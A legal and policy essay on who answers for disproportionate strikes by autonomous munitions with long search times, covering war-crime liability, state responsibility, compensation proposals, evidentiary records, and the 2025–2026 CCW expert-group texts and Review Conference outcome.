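Kwik and colleagues' design keeps the legal tests separate from the machine learning that supplies the scores, so that after a bad strike an investigator could see which tests it had passed. The investigator might still not know why the system had scored the harm as 1.5. Kwik and colleagues have not built or tested the design, and they acknowledge that some of its functions, such as telling fighters from civilians, may be very hard to achieve.

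### Should a commander rely on the check?

The best argument for a built-in check is that it can use sensor readings from the last seconds before a strike, when the commander's information may be six hours old. Zając adds that a human pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate of civilian harm to fit a limit, whereas software has no such desire. The software could still be biased in other ways, for example if its training images included few village houses.

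Zając also answers the objection about outdated orders by pointing out that a pilot or submarine crew out of radio contact may attack on instructions that no longer make sense, and nobody considers them criminals for it. But a pilot may notice white flags or an abandoned position and hold fire, while a munition will do so only if engineers foresaw those signs. Zając accepts that judgments about a target's importance can become outdated. A railway important to enemy supplies will probably matter as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defence may lose its importance within an hour.

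Daniele Amoroso, whom Zając quotes, objects that putting a "price tag" in civilian lives on each kind of target trivialises the judgment. Zając replies that doctors use rules drafted in advance to decide whom to treat first in an emergency, and that this does not make their decisions inhuman. The comparison is fair as far as consistency goes, but the doctors' rules share out scarce treatment among patients, while a price tag permits an army to kill people who gain nothing from the attack.

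The ICRC's objection is that the law requires people to determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks. On that view, a commander who launches without a sound forecast cannot make up for that failure by adding a software check for civilians. The check can still count as a precaution, especially if it can only call off strikes that a person has already judged lawful. The attacker loses a chance to hit the target if such a check wrongly detects civilians, but any civilians it misses are no worse off than without it, provided that the commander would have launched anyway.

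That condition may not hold. Suppose the check detects occupied houses nine times out of ten. Over farmland where a strike has a 2 per cent chance of landing beside such houses, it cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent. If the commander trusts the check enough to have the weapon search a populated district instead, where the chance is 30 per cent, the remaining risk is 3 per cent, which is higher than the 2 per cent over farmland with no check.

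## Who answers for a disproportionate strike?

A commander who trusts a munition's built-in check too much may send it over a populated district and kill far more civilians than the target's military value could justify. Criminal courts can punish individuals for war crimes, which are serious violations of the law of war. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for any violation by its forces, serious or not, and owes reparation. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that one strike can lead to both individual and state responsibility.

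### One strike, three commanders

Suppose a munition finds the radar truck beside a block of flats in a town, and the strike kills 12 civilians, far too many for one radar. The munition has no data link, so nobody could have stopped it. Consider three commanders who might have launched it:

- One knew what would happen. A reliable report said that the truck would stand beside the flats all evening with its radar on, and the commander confined the search to that street.
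- One was careless. The same report lay unread on the commander's desk, and the commander assumed that the truck would stay in the fields.
- One could not have known. The town had been empty for a week. After the launch a dam burst upstream, and families fleeing the flood moved into the flats.

The table adds a fourth commander, who knew only that the truck might drive into the town.

| What the commander knew at launch | War crime by the commander? | Breach by the state? |
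|---|---|---|
| The harm would be clearly excessive | Yes | Yes |
| The harm might be excessive | Doubtful under Additional Protocol I, unlikely under the Rome Statute | Yes, if a reasonable commander would not have launched |
| Nothing, through carelessness | No, but national law may punish it | Yes |
| Nothing, despite proper care | No | No, unless others serving the state were at fault |

### What a prosecutor must prove

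Article 85(3)(b) of Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to launch an indiscriminate attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause excessive" civilian harm. The person launching the attack must act wilfully, and the attack must kill or seriously injure someone.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out a similar crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv). A person commits it by intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The attack does not have to kill anyone, but the crime applies only in international wars.

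The words "clearly" and "overall" both help the defence. "Clearly" excludes close cases, which may be common, given how widely officers disagreed in Statman and colleagues' experiment. "Overall" lets the defence count distant gains. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, which sets out what prosecutors must prove, the advantage need not be close to the target in time or place. A commander could therefore point to an air raid 200 kilometres away that destroying the radar made easier.

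Article 30 sets the Statute's normal mental requirement as intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a consequence means that same awareness. Being aware that a consequence may occur is not enough.

For the crime of excessive harm, the International Criminal Court also requires the accused to have personally judged whether the harm was excessive. It does not require this for most other crimes that involve a value judgement, such as whether treatment was "inhumane". Read strictly, the rule would require acquitting a commander who knew that 12 people would die but never asked whether that was too many. The footnote that sets this rule adds that any evaluation of the commander's judgement must rest on the information available at the time, which may let a court reject an absurd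 valuation. Under the looser test in the Galić case, a commander who knew the circumstances could not avoid liability by refusing to weigh them.

The commander who knew about the flats should be guilty under either treaty. Judges may infer that knowledge from the facts, and a search area drawn around one street would be strong evidence of it.

### Why recklessness and negligence are hard to reach

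A reckless person foresees that an act may cause a forbidden result and takes that risk without justification. Many European legal systems have a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which the person foresees the result as likely and accepts it. A negligent person fails to foresee what a careful person would have foreseen.

According to the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. International tribunals have agreed in cases about attacks on civilians, although scholars still debate the point. Many scholars have concluded that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, and they dispute whether it leaves room for *dolus eventualis*. Bo and colleagues therefore think that someone who foresaw that an attack might be indiscriminate, and launched it anyway, could be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Statute.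 The same argument is harder to make about attacks that cause excessive harm, because Article 85(3)(b) of the Protocol requires knowledge as well as wilfulness.

Negligence is not enough for a conviction under either treaty, so the careless commander has committed no international crime. Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, although a prosecutor may use it as evidence of intent. National law can go further. Some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and others treat carelessness as a disciplinary or administrative offence. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing could cover some cases, because soldiers are immune from them only for acts that comply with the law of war.

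Even negligence may be hard to prove. If a confusing display hid the risk, or the commander had learned to trust a system that was usually right, the defence can argue that a careful person would have made the same mistake.

### What a long interval does to the proof

A commander who sees the truck beside the flats and fires a missile that lands a minute later knows roughly what will happen. In the earlier example of a six-hour search, the chance of a strike in the town was only one in ten. A commander who launched on that forecast knew the odds but could not know that the strike would kill 12 people. Because the search is longer, the commander is aware only of a risk, which makes prosecution very hard.

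A long interval between launch and strike also makes it easier for a commander who foresaw the harm to pass for a careless one. The commander can claim to have assumed the truck would stay in the fields, and hours of unpredictable driving make that claim plausible. Bruun and colleagues report that states disagree about how far in advance users can fulfil their legal duties, so a court would have no settled rule for deciding whether a six-hour forecast was itself careless.

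Even if the commander repeats the launch 100 times, as in the earlier example, there is still no clear crime. The commander can be practically certain that at least one munition will strike in a town. But if each strike is a separate attack, the commander does not know that any particular one will cause excessive harm. If all 100 launches form one attack, the average harm per radar stays below the example's limit, so the total does not look excessive.

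The interval also gives people time to learn more, but both treaties define the crime as launching an attack. Suppose the munition did have a data link, and an officer who took over in the fifth hour saw the truck beside the flats and let the search continue. The officer would breach the duty to cancel the attack, but Bo and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this would also be a war crime. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Neither officer may therefore be guilty of a war crime, because the first may have known too little at launch and the second did not launch the attack.

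### When the state answers

A state is responsible when a person's conduct breaches one of its international obligations and the law treats that conduct as the state's own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these conditions in 2001. A guilty mind is not required unless the broken rule requires one. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate.

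Under the reasonable-commander standard, the careless commander's state has broken the proportionality rule even though the commander has committed no international crime. If the commander could not have foreseen the harm, the strike did not break the rule.

The state may still be responsible even if the commander is innocent. Suppose the army's engineers had watched families move into the flats the day before the launch but told nobody at headquarters, so the commander did not know. Bo and colleagues describe two views of such cases. One is that a state can fulfil its duties through many people along the chain of command, so the engineers' knowledge counts when deciding whether the state broke the proportionality rule. The other is that a single person, such as the commander, has to make the whole legal judgement. The engineers' knowledge may not count on that view, but an army that fails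 to pass on such information has probably still broken its duty to take constant care.

States disagree about responsibility for malfunctions, though the US and Swiss positions are closer than they sound. The United States said in 2021 that unintended harm from an accident or equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland wrote in 2017 that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions, so its wording also requires an unlawful act. Neither government settled when a malfunction becomes an unlawful act. The case for treating it as one would be strong if engineers had recorded the fault in testing and nobody had fixed it.

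A state can breach its duties long before a launch. States must train their forces in the law of war and provide them with legal advisers, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons. Another state will seldom bring a claim over poor training alone, because the failure has not yet injured it.

### Superiors and the crimes of subordinates

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems at first to cover careless commanders. It makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if the commanders knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The commanders must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the knowledge required for the crime of launching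 a disproportionate attack.

But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the operator has read the report about the flats, says nothing and launches, the operator has committed the crime, and a commander who should have known of the plan may share responsibility. If neither has read the report, there is no crime for which the commander could answer.

The munition cannot be held criminally responsible in place of the operator, because a crime requires a guilty mind and the Rome Statute covers only human beings. Nor is an autonomous weapon like a soldier under command, as some scholars have suggested, because a commander must punish soldiers for their crimes and punishing a munition makes no sense.

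On what commanders should know about their weapons, Bo and colleagues cite Buchan and Tsagourias, who argue that a commander may be negligent for not installing an update that would make an autonomous weapon more accurate. The duty is sensible, but breaching it does not create liability under Article 28 unless a subordinate commits a crime.

### Operators, reviewers and designers

Operators can be guilty in their own right if they launch with the required knowledge, and they may know more than the commander. For instance, an operator who sets the search area may notice that it includes a school.

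The state has a duty to review weapons. A legal reviewer who carelessly approves a weapon commits no war crime, although the state may have broken its duty. The review can still help convict someone else. If the reviewer approved a munition only for open country, and its manual repeats that condition, using it over a town is evidence that the commander knew of the danger or intended the harm.

Designers are even harder to prosecute. Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is guilty only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wants to finish a product has no such purpose. The engineer may also have worked on only one part of the software, years before the war, without knowing who would use it. If the commander and operator were merely careless, they committed no crime that the engineer could have assisted. The state answers for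 a private company's conduct if the state directed or controlled the work. Otherwise it answers only for its own failures, such as skipping the legal review.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it is wrong to use a weapon unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, designers should not answer for what a machine does if they warned that it was unpredictable, and commanders should not answer for it if their orders no longer determine whom it attacks. He also argued that the machine itself cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using autonomous weapons in war would be unethical.

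Sparrow had in mind machines that learn and choose for themselves in ways nobody can predict. The argument fits the radar munition poorly, because people choose its target profile and search area. They can predict that it will dive on any matching radar it detects there, though not where that radar will be.

The usual answer is that whoever launches a weapon is responsible for the launch. Schmitt and Thurnher took this view, writing that humans would remain fully responsible. If a weapon is too unpredictable for a sound forecast, the wrong is the decision to launch it. Bo and colleagues make the related point that a design that prevents users from foreseeing a weapon's effects raises doubts about whether a state may lawfully field the weapon at all.

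This reply is convincing about blame, since the careless commander could have read the report and is at fault for the deaths. But it leaves open what should follow when that fault is not a crime. A reprimand may seem trivial beside 12 deaths, yet a long prison sentence would treat a careless officer like one who acted knowingly. The reply also offers the families little when nobody is at fault. Devitt states the ordinary view that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, which clears the commander surprised by the flood.

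### Making states pay

Another answer is for the state to pay compensation. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argued that autonomous weapons will eventually commit serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly risked, such as sinking a cruise ship or killing everyone in a village. The argument relies partly on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. In Crootof's view, no one can or should be criminally liable without wilful conduct, and the weapons are too useful to prohibit. Crootof proposed a model based on tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, which changed in the 19th century to deal with injuries from industrial machines. States would be strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, meaning they would pay without proof of fault.

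Strict liability would work better for the cruise ship than for a disproportionate strike. An investigator can tell from the wreck that the weapon hit a civilian object, but 12 deaths beside a radar truck do not prove a violation. The families would still have to show what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, which is much of the proof that strict liability is meant to spare them. If nobody could have foreseen the deaths, the strike was not a violation and the families would have no claim under this rule.

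Crootof's second article, *War Torts* (2022), addressed this problem by proposing that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. The families would then receive compensation whatever the commander knew. But states would owe far more, since they would also have to pay for harm from ordinary artillery and air strikes, and it is hard to see why they would agree. Crootof acknowledged in 2016 that states had shown little interest in international tort law. More than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage existed by then, but few had entered into force.

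Payment might not change how commanders behave either, since the money comes from the treasury, and a rich state could treat it as one more cost of war. Someone would also have to decide where families could bring claims. Families now depend largely on a government to act for them. The International Criminal Court can order reparations, but only against a person it has convicted.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that victims lose their remedy because nobody can tell who the perpetrator was or how the decision to kill came about. That uncertainty is a serious obstacle to prosecution, but it would matter much less under a compensation scheme like Crootof's later one, where families would only need to show whose weapon caused the harm.

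### What records would show what the commander knew?

The commander who knew and the careless commander launched the same munition at the same truck. A court may be able to tell them apart only if it establishes whether the commander read the report. Records made before launch are more useful for this than the munition's log, which would be of limited help because it records what the sensors detected and what the weapon did.

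| Record from before launch | What it could show |
|---|---|
| A log of who opened the intelligence report, and when | Whether the commander knew about the flats |
| The staff's estimate of civilian deaths, with the date of its data | What harm the commander had reason to expect |
| The order, with its purpose and end time | What military advantage the commander expected, and for how long |
| The search area, time limit and target profile | Which strikes the commander allowed |
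| The test report, manual and conditions from the legal review | What the commander could have learned about the weapon |
| The lawyer's advice and the commander's answer | Whether the commander weighed the harm against the advantage |

The last record is especially important at the International Criminal Court, where the prosecutor must prove that the commander made that value judgement. Devitt's advance control directive could combine most of these documents, and investigators could examine it after an incident.

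Some governments expect autonomy to improve the evidence. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers" and of their assessments of whether a weapon suited a particular operation. However, machine learning can make a weapon's behavior hard to explain, because investigators can see the software's inputs and outputs but not always why those inputs produced those outputs. This is a bigger obstacle to explaining why a weapon struck a bus than to proving what its commander knew about the traffic.

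A commander who fears prosecution may prefer not to ask for a written casualty estimate, because an estimate of 12 deaths can show that the commander knew of the expected deaths in a case that would otherwise look like carelessness. Armies can reduce this temptation by forbidding any launch without a recorded estimate and making a missing estimate a disciplinary offence in itself.

According to Bo and colleagues, outside investigators generally need a state's cooperation to see such records, unless the UN Security Council has given them binding authority. Critics say internal investigations favour military sources over civilian ones and miss repeated failures because they treat each incident separately. Administrative investigations can examine a wider range of breaches than criminal investigations can, so they may best suit the careless commander's case, which involves a broken rule but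 no international crime.

A court can sometimes find a state responsible without such records. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the place where the evidence lay. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, and later ordered it to pay compensation. Families or governments seeking compensation for a delayed strike could argue for similar treatment when the attacker holds all the records. A prosecutor would have less freedom to rely on inference, because criminal judges may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt.

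## What have states agreed?

Courts and investigators have to judge a delayed strike mainly by general rules that states wrote with other weapons in mind. For more than ten years, states have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. These include the 1996 protocol on mines and a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

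The convention has 128 member states, but a protocol binds only those that join it. By May 2026, 111 had joined the protocol on lasers, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. This helps keep the United States, Russia, China and India in the talks, since nobody can outvote them, but it also lets any of them block wording it dislikes.

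In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate appears in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding document, so opponents of a treaty could take part without giving up their position. The group met for 30 days over three years, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text.

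### From the December draft to the September report

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by" international humanitarian law. It also listed measures that states "should" take, including limits on what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and how often. The draft was provisional because the group had agreed that no part was final until members accepted the whole.

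The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. The table compares the draft with the adopted elements, as 日本時事新聞 and the delegates described them.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, and strike only military objects | Limit the types of target | Weaker |
| Limit duration and area | Limit duration and area | Kept |
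| Limit the number of engagements | Not listed | Gone |
| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | People must be able to understand the anticipated effects | Weaker |
| Timely deactivation, or a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism | Deactivation or neutralisation where feasible | Weaker |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | Missing, according to France | Gone |
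| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect | Reworded |

The text under discussion in the final week no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC were among those who asked to restore it. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the limit, but thought it useful to make a weapon stop after a set number of strikes until someone reauthorises it. For a drone with four missiles, this would give a person a chance to look again between strikes.

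The ICRC also wanted to restore wording from an earlier draft confining these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Without such wording, limiting a munition to one model of requisitioned lorry satisfies the measure as fully as limiting it to a military radar.

The words "where feasible" greatly weaken the measure on deactivation. The law of war already requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so the new text requires little more of an army that can show that jamming made a data link impracticable. The December draft was not strict either, because a munition without a link could have met it by self-destructing when its time limit expired.

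Omitting the prohibition on using weapons with unforeseeable effects was a bigger loss. In den Bosch told states preparing for the November conference that the report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement is valuable for training and testing. But the ICRC says a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. Commanders should therefore understand what their weapon will do, but the text does not expressly forbid them to launch it if they can't.

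Some of the cuts came late, and Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. According to the peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned of a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs as early as the March session. In den Bosch nevertheless called the outcome "a monumental result", and the United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

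The limits that survived were already in the group's 2023 report, which advised states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three more years of talks changed little on those points.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Sari quotes this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and points out that the word "capable" makes it very broad. It might cover a networked sensor merely because the sensor could help find a target for an autonomous weapon.

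日本時事新聞 reports that the paragraph excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on both the specific target and the timing. One delegation had objected to adding the timing requirement. It argued that people have already made the critical judgment once they determine the target, according to a United Nations transcript. But the timing makes a delayed strike hard to judge. If a commander sends a munition after one known radar truck and lets its software determine when to strike over six hours, the added requirement seems to mean that the paragraph still covers the munition, even though a person chose the target.

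A munition that searches for any radar of a certain model is an easier case. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding on the last afternoon that a "specific group of targets" means something like a particular formation that people have identified. The transcript also records that a weapon that picks its target from within a class still fits the description of an autonomous weapon.

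### Is judgment at launch enough?

In the final week, delegates also argued about what people must still be able to do after activation. The chair had proposed letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with the law. Israel, Norway and Singapore responded very differently.

Israel said people might exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. It saw no legal requirement for a human determination in each use, and wanted the text to focus on whether the use complies with the law, not on how people reach that result. It also disliked the phrase "human judgment and control", because some readers would take it to mean someone must control the weapon throughout its operation.

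Norway argued that a determination before activation may be enough in some cases but not all. It relied on the duty of constant care in Article 57, which it read as requiring people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. It therefore wanted people to "retain the capacity to give effect to such judgments" while the weapon operates.

Singapore objected that this would mean constant human control, which it considered impossible. It gave the example of air defence, where there may be only seconds to react to an incoming threat. Norway replied that it did not mean constant control, only that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

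Suppose that in the third hour of the search for the radar truck, a staff officer learns that refugees have moved into the village. Under Israel's approach, the force may have done enough if it had programmed the munition to avoid the village. Under Norway's approach, if the law requires the officer to reassess the attack, the officer also needs a way to act on the result, such as a data link. Singapore's objection is strong for a ten-second interception but weak here, because the officer has hours to act.

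Pakistan identified a gap in any rule that requires only a good-faith determination. A careful commander would satisfy such a rule whatever the weapon could then do. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may choose the search area with every care and still have no means of stopping the munition.

The United States had opposed the term "human control" in 2025. Reaching Critical Will reported that the United States called the term new, said that the law of war does not require it, and noted that states understand it differently. According to Pakistan, the United States suggested in the final week that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use.

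The report refers to control and human judgment that people exercise "directly or indirectly", wording that is compatible with both Israel's position and Norway's. Before joining the consensus, Turkey said for the record that this wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States took up the report at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

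The conference endorsed the September elements and told the experts to meet for ten days a year and turn them into a full document by 2028. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate" and leaves the document's legal force open. In their 2028 report, the experts must recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol. They too decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation to adopt one. Their next session starts on 1 March 2027.

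The legal news site Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Most states want to go further. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call on CCW members to move to negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China was among the 9 states that abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That count is a better measure, though it also includes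 states that have not committed themselves.

### Existing law or a treaty?

The United States supports a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it as technology and military practice change and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use it properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

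Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Israel also regards existing law as sufficient. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and asked for enough time to continue deliberating. China supported developing rules further within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to all.

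The proportionality rule already imposes the basic duty, as those who consider existing law sufficient argue. Their view is less convincing on how to apply that duty when a long time passes between activation and strike, because states still disagree about when an attack begins and whether people must be able to act on new information after activation. Two armies could therefore accept the same rule and follow very different practices. Austria similarly warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

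The ICRC's proposals would settle some of these differences. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed a binding instrument that would keep the elements the experts had already worked out, ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. At the final session, the ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

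A treaty that listed permitted targets would also have to keep the duty to verify targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that a sensor meant to detect rocket launchers may mistake an ice-cream van for one.

A treaty without the main military powers would also not cover many of the weapons. Japan argued in 2024 for effective rules that all the relevant states could accept, instead of legally binding ones. The objection is serious, but waiting for every state to agree lets those most reluctant to accept limits decide how strict the limits are.

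### What changes for a six-hour search?

Suppose a commander is about to send the radar-hunting munition over farmland that includes a village. The order specifies one model of radar, a mapped area and a six-hour limit. The munition has no data link because the enemy is jamming the area.

This order could satisfy every limit in the September report. It restricts the type of target, the duration and the area, and the commander can argue that deactivation was not feasible. The limits include no maximum area or duration, as the ICRC told the final session. Leaving the village inside the search area would not break any of them, although it might well violate the proportionality rule.

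The report would matter more if the commander had set no time limit. The CCW's members have agreed by consensus that limiting duration is one way to comply with the law, so a reviewer could reasonably ask why the commander did not set one. Their agreement might help show what a reasonable commander would have done, but it would not be conclusive, because the elements are not binding.

The December draft would have changed little for this order. Its ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects referred back to what the law of war already requires, and a munition with one warhead can strike only once. Restoring the limit on engagements would matter much more for a drone that carries several missiles.

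A treaty on the ICRC's terms would change the commander's order. The radar would remain a permitted target, but if the treaty also confined these weapons to places without civilians, as the ICRC has proposed, the commander would have to exclude the village and any occupied farms from the search area or use another weapon.
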